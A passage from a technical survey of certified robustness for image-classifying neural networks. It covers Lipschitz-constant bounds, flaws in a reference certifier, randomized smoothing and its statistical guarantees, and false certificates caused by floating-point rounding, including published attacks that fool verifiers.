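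This problem, known generally as gradient masking, can also arise by accident. The sigmoid function levels off for large inputs, where a computer may round its tiny gradient to zero. CLEVER cannot detect this. Goodfellow accepts that a user who knows the cause may be able to remove it, but other users will see a good score and no warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied six months later in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, arguing that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any staircase and can work around it. Their method runs the input through the staircase as usual, but computes the gradient as if the staircase returned its input unchanged. Attackers had already used the same technique to defeat defences that hide gradients.

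Weng and colleagues tested the method on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients: reducing each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. For 100 images, with the strongest rival class as the target, the average score fell from 0.142 without preprocessing to 0.102 with reduced colours and 0.115 with JPEG. Masking therefore did not inflate the scores when the designers knew where it was, and Weng and colleagues concluded that the concern could be "safely eliminated".

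The experiment shows only that the substitute gradient handles known masking, so Goodfellow's point about unknown masking still stands. The substitute also describes a network without the real network's steps, so it cannot bound their effect. With 3-bit colour, brightness 31 becomes 0 and brightness 32 stays 32, so changing a pixel by one level can change what the network receives by 32 levels.

The same paper adds a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the example and an estimate of how fast the gradient changes nearby. It was higher than the original score for 82% of images when the target was the strongest rival class, but for only 24% when the target was a random class. Since the estimate comes from samples, the new score doesn't provide a guarantee either.

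### Approaching a layer's norm from below or above

A sound alternative is to find an upper bound for each layer and multiply the bounds. For ℓ∞ distances, the constant of a layer's weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is easy to calculate exactly. For ℓ2 distances, it is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Programs approximate the spectral norm by repeating a simple calculation, and the choice of calculation determines whether the result is too high or too low.

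Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a weight matrix M. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the length of Mv divided by the length of v. The spectral norm is the maximum of this ratio over all nonzero vectors, so the estimate approaches it from below.

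Gram iteration replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this several times. It then calculates the Frobenius norm of the final matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and takes its square root once for each squaring. The result is always an upper bound because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each squaring makes the most stretched direction more dominant, which brings the two norms closer together.

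A layer that doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged has a spectral norm of exactly 2. The table shows both methods, with power iteration starting from (1, 1).

| Repetitions | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

After two repetitions, the estimates from power iteration and Gram iteration are both within 0.2% of the true norm, but only the one from Gram iteration is safe to use in a certificate. If power iteration starts from (0, 1), it stays there and wrongly gives a norm of 1. A random starting vector makes this failure very unlikely, but the estimate is still at or below the true norm.

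The extra work is necessary because errors multiply from layer to layer. The Frobenius norm without any squaring and another simple formula both give upper bounds, but Murray found that on his networks they put each hidden layer's norm 4 to 16 times too high. The product across all layers was 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times too large, which would have left no certificates.

Even when each layer's norm is exact, the product of the norms can exceed the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer doubles the first number in a two-number vector and leaves the second unchanged, while the second layer leaves the first number unchanged and doubles the second. Both layers have norm 2, so the product is 4. The network's constant is only 2, because the layers stretch different directions and together double every vector.

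### Flaws in a reference implementation

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. They based it on globally robust networks, a method by Leino and colleagues that trains a network to have large margins relative to its global Lipschitz constant. While writing it, they found flaws in Leino and colleagues' code that let it issue false certificates.

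One flaw was in power iteration. After each step, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which is added to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless unless the length is itself tiny. A layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵ shrinks the vector to 10⁻¹⁰ at each step, so the added number is ten times the vector's length. In a small demonstration, the code returned a constant of about 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ for this layer instead of 10⁻⁵.

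An attacker can make the error much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network computes the same function, but the smaller weights make the code compute a far lower Lipschitz constant. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The test set had 10,000 images, and attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of those the code had certified.

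Another flaw was that the code certified a prediction at any radius if all the scores were equal, although the true radius is zero when classes tie. An attacker with full access to a network can search for an input whose scores are all zero, and the researchers found such inputs for their MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. In a third case, rounding turned the Lipschitz constant of a network with extremely small weights into zero, so the code certified every prediction at every radius.

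The Dafny certifier uses Gram iteration and makes every approximation err upwards. It shortens numbers to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable, and adds a bound on the resulting error to the norm. It calculates square roots with Heron's method, which approaches the root from above. It also tightens the product by replacing the norm of the last layer with the length of the difference between the two weight rows that produce the scores being compared.

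The table compares its results with those of the original code on ordinary networks trained for global robustness.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Certified, original code | Certified, Dafny | Time to compute the constants in Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | About 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 19 hours |

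On networks that nobody had tampered with, the proved upper bounds removed at most 0.3 percentage points of the certificates, so they added assurance with almost no loss of precision. Most of the extra work was computing time, because Dafny's exact fractions are slow. Murray later ran Gram iteration in ordinary computer arithmetic while tracking the rounding error, which reduced the CIFAR-10 calculation to 19.5 seconds. One gap remains in the Dafny proof because it assumes the network itself runs without rounding.

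### How much precision the global constant loses

A sound Lipschitz constant can still be far too large. Tobler and colleagues compared the share of images certified as robust with the share for which attacks disproved robustness on the MNIST network, and Murray did the same for the CIFAR-10 network. The shares below include images that the network labels wrongly.

| Share of test images | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.141 |
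|---|---|---|
| Certified | 95.7% | 46.1% |
| Refuted by an attack | 2.5% | 33.4% |
| Undecided | 1.7% | 20.5% |

On MNIST, the global constant loses very little. On CIFAR-10, the true share of stable predictions is between 46.1% and 66.6%. Murray takes the fifth of predictions left undecided as a sign that the global constant is loose there, but a stronger attack might refute some of them. PGD alone refuted 3,148 of the 10,000 test images, and a more adaptive attack refuted all of those and another 194.

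Murray also compared the method with DeepPoly. The certified accuracies in the table don't account for rounding when the network runs. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, and the version used here has 47 classes.

| Network | Global constant | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 97.09% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 49.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 41.26% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 54.54% |

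DeepPoly had an easier task in this comparison, because it works with ℓ∞ boxes and Murray gave it a box that fits inside the ℓ2 ball. But the training method was designed to keep the global constant small, which favours the simpler certificate. With that training, a single constant for the whole network can certify more than a detailed analysis of every neuron. Murray's certifier was also much faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, whereas DeepPoly took 104 to 631 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

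### Networks built with a known constant

Another approach is to build the network from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1 too, so there is no need to estimate it after training. If the input changes by ε in ℓ2 distance, the vector of scores changes by at most ε. The difference between two scores can change by up to √2ε, so the certified radius is the margin between the top two scores divided by √2.

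Brau and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a CIFAR-10 image. On ResNet-56, an ordinary network, the margin was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the certified radius for the same image was about 0.24. A large margin is therefore not evidence of a large radius unless the constant is known.

Orthogonal matrices are the usual building blocks. An orthogonal matrix leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so it stretches no direction more than another, and multiplying the layers' norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant only slightly. For example, the small network's first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, and its final sum has norm √2. The product of these norms, 2, equals the network's ℓ2 constant, whereas for ℓ∞ distances the product was twice the true value.

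Designers can keep the matrices orthogonal in several ways. A penalty during training pulls them towards orthogonality but does not make them exactly orthogonal, so the constant may end up slightly above 1. Other methods compute each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. A simpler formula divides the matrix by its spectral norm, but power iteration can underestimate that norm, which leaves the layer's constant above 1.

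*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead changes the training step so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. The exact update requires the matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. For small updates, the method uses only the first few terms of the exponential's series, which introduces small errors, and at the end of every pass through the training data it resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some of its values by one position, which also preserves length. In place of the ReLU, it takes the absolute value of some of the numbers.

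The resets matter for the guarantee because small errors in the layers' norms multiply. If each of 32 layers had a norm of 1.001, the whole network's constant could be as high as 1.03, and radii calculated with a constant of 1 could be 3% too large. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

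The next table gives the certified accuracy, for ℓ2 balls, of models trained without extra images. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The last column is LipNeXt's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset and radius | Best earlier network | LipNeXt | LipNeXt, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 70.6% | 73.2% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 49.0% | 45.9% | 81.5% |
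| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 40.2% | 44.1% | 57.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 29.0% | 35.0% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 37.6% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 14.2% | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The radius of 36/255, about 0.141, is the same as for Murray's CIFAR-10 network, which had a certified accuracy of 35.95%. LipNeXt certifies twice as many images correctly, and its certified accuracy rises to 81.7% with artificially generated training images. LipNeXt's known Lipschitz constant is only part of the reason, since the network is also far larger and has a structure suited to images. Tobler and colleagues suspected that plain ReLU networks like theirs lack the capacity to be both accurate and globally robust on CIFAR-10.

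Larger networks do not always certify more images. At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters certified 45.9%, but one with 256 million certified only 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. The earlier network that certified 49.0% classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet at 36/255, an earlier network with 86 million parameters reached 40.7% when trained with generated images, half a point below a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters trained without them.

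Building these networks to be certifiable also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the best LipNeXt network classifies 57.0% of these images correctly, compared with 70.6% for the unconstrained MobileNet that Weng and colleagues tested in 2018. The design also excludes attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind current language models. Standard attention multiplies the input by itself, so its output can change arbitrarily fast and it has no global Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

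## Certificates that hold with high probability

Random sampling can certify networks that have no usable Lipschitz constant and are too large for branch and bound. It requires only the network's outputs. However, the user must accept a small probability, fixed in advance, that a certificate is false.

### Confidence in a claim and the share of a region

"With 99.9% confidence, the region contains no differently classified input" is a different claim from "at most 0.1% of the region is differently classified". The first covers every input in the region, and its 0.1% is the chance that the sampling led to a wrong result. The second allows counterexamples as long as they fill no more than 0.1% of the region. In the small network with ε = 0.61, inputs with a negative margin fill about 0.8% of the square, so at least 99% of the square gets class A, but the prediction is not constant.

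Random sampling can easily support a claim about how much of a region is classified differently. If a share s of the region is classified differently, n random inputs from the region all miss it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 0.1%, this probability drops below 0.001 at n = 6,905, regardless of the network's size or input dimension. If all 6,905 samples agree, a tester can state with 99.9% confidence that less than 0.1% of the region is classified differently.

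Such a statement gives little protection against an attacker. Suppose a region in 10 dimensions contains a differently classified pocket of the same shape, one hundredth as wide. The pocket fills (1/100)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ of the volume, so a billion random samples would have a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ of hitting it. But if the margin slopes down towards the pocket, PGD can follow the slope to it in a few steps. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations take fairly little computation to find, but rarely turn up by chance unless they are large.

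Plain sampling is also slow to measure very small shares. Webb and colleagues proposed a more efficient estimate in 2019, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did not use it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing can use samples to support a claim about every input in a ball because it changes the classifier. To classify x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, runs the network on the result, and repeats this with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the network would output most often over infinitely many repetitions. A tiny pocket of inputs that the network classifies differently hardly affects these frequencies, so the verifier does not need to find it.

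The vote also cannot change quickly as x moves, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs cover almost the same area. Suppose class A wins a share p of the votes at x. Cohen and colleagues asked which network with that share would lose the most votes if x moved by a distance r. The answer is a network with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. After the move, A's share is still

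Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Class A keeps its majority while this share is above ½, which gives the certified ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At a distance of 0.3, A still has at least 75% of the votes.

The true share p is unknown, so the verifier estimates it:

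1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most frequent class, A.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on A's true share, using a chosen error rate α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above ½, put it into the formula in place of p and certify that radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a class chosen for its high vote share in one sample tends to have a higher share in that sample than its true share. With probability at least 99.9%, the procedure either abstains or returns a radius within which the smoothed prediction is constant.

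No method can certify a larger radius from p alone, because some network with the same p changes its answer just outside the ball. For a particular network, however, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number. With σ = 1, suppose the network answers B on an interval around 0 that contains 49% of the noise, and A everywhere else. Moving the input away from 0 only reduces B's share, so the smoothed classifier answers A everywhere and its true radius is unlimited. The certified radius at 0 is Φ⁻¹(0.51), or about 0.025.

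### The certificate does not cover the original network

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, as *Position* (2025) also notes. With σ = 0.5, the small network classifies about 85% of the noisy copies of (0, 0) as A, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 0.53 there. At (0.57, 0), the original network still outputs A, with a margin of 0.06, but it classifies about 52% of the noisy copies as B, so the smoothed classifier outputs B. If an owner certifies inputs by voting over noisy copies and then runs the original network once to save time, the certificates do not apply to the result.

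A working system therefore has to vote on every prediction, but it can use a smaller vote and abstain when the result is close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. An attacker can raise the abstention rate by moving an image to a point just inside the certified radius where A's share is barely above half. The smoothed prediction there is still A, but the result of a small vote is too close to confirm it.

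### How the number of votes limits the radius

If all n copies vote for A, the lower bound on A's share is α^(1/n). The table shows the resulting radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all voting for A | Lower bound on the share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

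These radii are upper limits, since no vote can be better than unanimous. Even a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere would get a radius of only 1.91 from 100,000 copies. When the vote is split, extra copies soon add little. If 90% of the copies vote for A, the certified radius is about 0.38 with 100 copies and about 0.63 with 100,000. It would be 0.64 if the true share were known to be exactly 90%.

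More noise raises the ceiling but makes the images harder to recognise. The next table gives the certified accuracy of three smoothed ResNet-50 networks, which Cohen and colleagues measured on 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The accuracy is zero where the radius exceeds the network's ceiling.

| σ | Radius 0 (accuracy) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Ceiling |
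|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 1.91 |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% | 3.81 |

An error rate of 0.001 applies to each image separately, so over 10,000 images it allows up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects the certified accuracy for this. If the procedure certifies 61% of 10,000 images correctly, the true certified accuracy is at least 60.8% with 99.9% confidence.

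A user can also demand 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates hold, by setting α to 10⁻⁷ for each image. With 100,000 copies, this lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.80.

The confidence level describes how often the procedure succeeds. It guarantees nothing about an individual estimate after the fact, as Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. An improvement proposed in the same paper shows why. The usual Clopper-Pearson lower bound is too cautious for most values of p because n votes have only n + 1 possible results. Voráček adds a random number W between 0 and 1, which changes the bound for a unanimous vote to (α/W)^(1/n). With W = 0.5, the radius from 100 copies rises from 0.75 to 0.78. But if W is below 0.001, the bound becomes 1 and the certified radius is unlimited.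 This happens in only one draw in 1,000, so the 99.9% confidence level is correct, although anyone who saw W would reject the certificate.

Some simpler formulas break the guarantee. The usual normal approximation subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error. When every copy votes for A, that error is zero, so the formula would give an unlimited radius. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that approximate intervals can overestimate the radius when samples are few or shares are extreme, and uses exact intervals instead.

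### Reducing the number of samples

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds in 2019. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at that speed, the 50,000 images usually used for testing would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor.

Much of this work is unnecessary when the verifier only needs to check whether a fixed radius r holds. It then has to decide whether A's share is above Φ(r/σ), and a few hundred votes may settle that. It cannot recompute an ordinary confidence bound after every vote and stop when the result looks good, because each check adds another chance of error. Voráček solves this with an imaginary betting game. For every possible share p, a gambler starts with one coin and bets on each vote at odds that are fair if p is the true share. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 coins is at most 1 in 1,000.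 The verifier can therefore discard p as soon as its gambler reaches 1,000 coins, and can stop once the remaining values all lie on one side of the threshold.

On CIFAR-10, this took an average of 531 samples for a radius of 0.5 and about 2,100 to 2,200 for radii of 1.25 and 2. An earlier adaptive method took 1,976 to 4,623. Measuring the share itself to within an interval 0.01 wide still took about 200,000 samples per image.

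A more precise formula can also give a larger radius from the same votes. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) treats all the other classes as a single rival, so it certifies nothing if A wins with less than half the votes. A second formula uses the runner-up's share q:

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With σ = 0.5, p = 40% and q = 10%, this gives a radius of 0.26. But the verifier now needs bounds on the shares of several classes that all hold at once. For 1,000 classes, dividing α = 0.001 equally leaves an error rate of one in a million for each, which loosens every bound. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, put the rarer classes into one group, so that α may be split among as few as three groups. They also found that earlier work, including Voráček's, had divided α incorrectly for this formula, and gave a counterexample. The sample counts above use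 only the winner's share, so this error does not affect them.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling noisy inputs with a calculation on class probabilities. They report that this reduces the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten.

### Guarantees that hold on average over inputs

Weakening the guarantee reduces computation the most. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict, from a clean image and in a single run, the vote share that 10,000 noisy copies would give. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of images to find how much to subtract so that the result is a valid lower bound for a chosen fraction of images. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 70.26% of images correctly, compared with 70.88% for the full vote, and on all four datasets its certified accuracy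 was within 0.84 percentage points of the full vote's. It required less total computation than the full vote after about 50,000 images.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts any radius above zero and uses an error rate of 25% for both methods. For the second network, that rate is an average over images, so the guarantee allows overestimates of the share on 2,500 of 10,000 images in expectation.

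Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a stricter average. They approve a prediction if the network's score on one noisy copy of the input is above a threshold, and guarantee that for at most 5% of all inputs, an attacker has changed the prediction and the system still approves it. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and count how often the one-copy test approves an image that the certificate does not cover.

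An attacker can raise the approval rate by moving the input, so the threshold on clean images must be below 5%. The smoothing formula gives the required rate as Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). The table shows this rate for σ = 0.5, with the ImageNet results for ResNet-50. The full vote used 2,000 copies.

| Radius | Allowed rate on clean images | Measured rate | Certified accuracy, full vote | Certified accuracy, quick test |
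|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 2.29% | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 1.25% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.26% | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | – | 41.1% | none |

At a radius of 0.75, 500 images are too few to establish the allowed rate, because the method counts the unseen test image as a possible error and one in 501 is already 0.2%. At the smaller radii, the test replaces 1,950 runs of the network with one. Choosing the label still takes 50 runs, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51.

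### Smoothing with many inputs

The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) does not depend explicitly on the number of inputs, but a fixed ℓ2 radius is a weaker guarantee for a larger image. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 2 × 2 pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the resolution can carry twice the noise and remain as recognisable as the smaller version. Its certified ℓ2 radius then doubles.

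This does not solve the problem for ℓ∞ balls. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, and in n dimensions the corners of a box of radius r lie r√n from its centre, so an ℓ2 ball of radius R contains only boxes of radius up to R/√n. The result that no larger ℓ2 radius can be certified from p also means that no box with corners outside the ball can be certified from p. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0013, a third of one brightness step.

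To cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet, a certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of about 3.2, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels would reduce the noisy image to a 32 × 32 thumbnail whose noise still had a standard deviation of 0.46. Despite the noise, the network would have to pick the same one of 1,000 classes almost every time.

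On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball must have a radius of 1.74 to contain the ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255. The best smoothed network that Cohen and colleagues list certified 14% of images at radius 1.5, so it certified at most 14% at 1.74. Branch and bound certified about 35% at 8/255 on the networks described in the 2026 contest report. These limits on smoothing apply to Gaussian noise and to certificates that use only the vote. Delattre and colleagues obtain larger radii by also using the original network's Lipschitz constant.

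High dimension also affects accuracy. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet image typically has length 194, about a hundred times the largest certifiable radius. These noisy copies look very different from ordinary training images, so the network usually has to be trained on noisy images.

### When a stated risk is worth accepting

For ℓ2 balls, smoothing certifies larger regions on larger networks than methods without an error probability. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a smoothed network from 2019 certified 37% of images, while LipNeXt, built with a known Lipschitz constant, certified 22.4% in 2026. Zargarbashi and colleagues smoothed a vision transformer preceded by a program that removes noise from the image, and certified 48.2% at a radius of 0.75. They also smoothed a news text classifier, which had a certified accuracy of 84.7% against the insertion of one token (a word or part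 of one). The networks in these comparisons differ in much more than the type of certificate, but the advantage is large and the error probability is only 0.001.

Brau and colleagues object that smoothing needs a great deal of computation and gives only probabilistic guarantees. Computation is the more serious problem, because the system must take a vote over many noisy copies of every input it receives, whereas lowering the error rate reduces the certified radius only slightly. The error rate must be low enough to allow for repeated attempts. If an attacker can submit an input 1,000 times, an error rate of 0.001 allows up to a 63% chance of at least one false certificate. The noise must also be fresh and unpredictable, because an attacker who knows it can search for an input that wins the vote under that particular noise. The stated error rate covers only sampling error, not rounding or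 software errors.

Guarantees that hold only on average are much harder to rely on against an attacker. If one class makes up 5% of the inputs, the quick test could be wrong about every image in that class and still meet a 5% limit. An attacker who chooses which images to submit could concentrate on that class. The limit is also measured against all inputs, so the share of approvals that are false can be higher than 5%. At a radius of 0.14, the test approves 56% of images, so up to 9% of its approvals could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed 5% in particular classes, and suggest uses such as auditing large datasets, monitoring, and deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

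For that last use, they run the full vote only on images that the quick test rejects, which reduces the average from 2,000 runs per image to 829. The share of certified images rises from 70.06% to 72.35%, but the extra 2.29 points are images that the quick test approved and the full vote did not certify. Running the full vote only on the approved images would keep the separate guarantee for each image, but it would take an average of about 1,150 runs per image and certify about 54% of all images.

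## False certificates from rounding and software errors

The proofs behind the methods described so far treat every number as exact. Computers round the result of almost every operation to a limited number of digits, so a running network's scores can differ slightly from those in the proof. Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculations, and its code can contain bugs. A verifier can therefore issue false certificates even if its method has been proved sound.

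### Rounding in the network and in the verifier

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each value as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Rounding is easier to see on an imaginary computer that keeps only three decimal digits, so that 1.198 becomes 1.20. For the small network with ε = 0.599, the smallest margin is 1.2 − 1.198 = 0.002, so the claim is true and an exact verifier certifies it. But at (0.599, 0), the three-digit computer adds 0.599 to 0.599 and gets 1.20, so classes A and B tie and the certificate is false for the network as it runs on that computer.

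Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. On the same computer, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Two machines that add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders can therefore compute different scores from the same network and input.

A verifier rounds its own intermediate results too. For a linear classifier with weights (1, 1) and an input with a score of 1, the true ℓ2 radius is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. The three-digit computer rounds √2 to 1.41, divides 1 by that and reports 0.709. A ball of this radius contains differently classified inputs, even if the classifier itself runs without rounding. A verifier that calculates exactly avoids this error, but its certificate still describes a network that runs without rounding, and deployed networks round their results.

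### Attacks on existing verifiers

Rounding is most likely to matter when a region ends just short of a counterexample. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adjusted the brightness of test images until they lay almost exactly ε from a trained network's decision boundary. A complete verifier certified these images, but the network, when run, classified other inputs within ε of them differently. Jia and Rinard also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results, so loose bounds do not protect against someone who controls the network.

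Their search on the trained network refuted certificates only for altered images, whereas Jin and colleagues attacked unaltered MNIST images. They moved each image towards the decision boundary in steps of 10⁻⁵ until the prediction changed, measured the distance, and ran a verifier on a ball of exactly that radius. The ball contains a known counterexample, so a sound verifier should never certify it.

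| Verifier and network | Counterexamples found | Balls wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, one hidden neuron | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver, 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |
| Mixed-integer solver, 100 hidden neurons, all ReLUs on | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |

These percentages probably overstate the problem, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can also underestimate the distance to a counterexample, so some counterexamples may lie just outside the certified ball. For linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues repeated the test using an upper bound on the true distance. The attack's success rate fell from about 50% to about 5% on random classifiers, and its highest rate on classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits fell from 23% to 0.16%.

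The size of the rounding error in a certified radius depends on the number of operations and the size of the numbers. For one MNIST image, Jin and colleagues found a radius that was too large only in the thirteenth decimal place, which hardly matters to someone worried about visible changes to a picture. But in a linear classifier that combined very large inputs with very small weights, the error reached about 1,000. No fixed deduction from the radius is therefore safe for every network.

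Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The three-digit computer would place √2 between 1.41 and 1.42, then divide 1 by 1.42 and round down to get a valid radius of 0.704. With this change, none of the attacks on random linear classifiers succeeded. PyRAT uses the same technique, but its developers promise floating-point soundness only on CPUs, not on GPUs.

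A malicious supplier can design a network that exploits a verifier's rounding errors to obtain a false certificate. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks with a hidden trigger, a pattern in the input that changes the prediction. A complete verifier certified these networks as robust because rounding in its mixed-integer solver hid the trigger's effect.

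Szász and colleagues described an attack in 2025 that better arithmetic in the verifier would not have stopped. Their networks respond to the computing environment, such as the order in which a machine adds numbers or the precision it uses, so a network can behave normally on one machine and swap its classes on another. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic certifies the network correctly, since it really is robust in exact arithmetic, but the certificate doesn't apply to the machine that runs it. Szász and colleagues proved that their networks mislead every sound verifier they knew of. The attacker has to control the weights, so the danger is greatest for owners who download or buy a network.

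### Whether slack absorbs the rounding

Complete verifiers are vulnerable to rounding errors because they certify regions right up to the nearest counterexample. Conservative verifiers usually stop well short of it, which might leave enough slack to absorb any rounding. Murray tested this idea on the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which uses a global Lipschitz constant and therefore overestimates how fast the margin can change. That certifier calculates in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

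In the small network, the product of the layers' constants is 4, twice the true Lipschitz constant, and certifies any radius below 0.3 at (0, 0). The margin within that radius never falls below 0.6, so three-digit rounding cannot change the prediction. At (0.597, 0), the exact margin is only 0.006, but the check still passes for ε = 0.001 because 0.006 is more than 4 × 0.001. At (0.598, 0), which is in the certified region, the three-digit computer rounds 0.598 + 0.598 = 1.196 to 1.20, and the classes tie. The certificate is false despite the overestimated constant, because the slack in the check shrinks with ε and the rounding errors do not.

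Murray found the same effect in ordinary trained networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Murray's search starts at a test image, crosses the decision boundary, then repeatedly halves the distance back until it has two almost identical inputs that the running network classifies differently. It found false certificates on all three networks, stopping at 30 for each. The radii depended on the precision of the arithmetic.

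| Format | Largest relative error of one rounding | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

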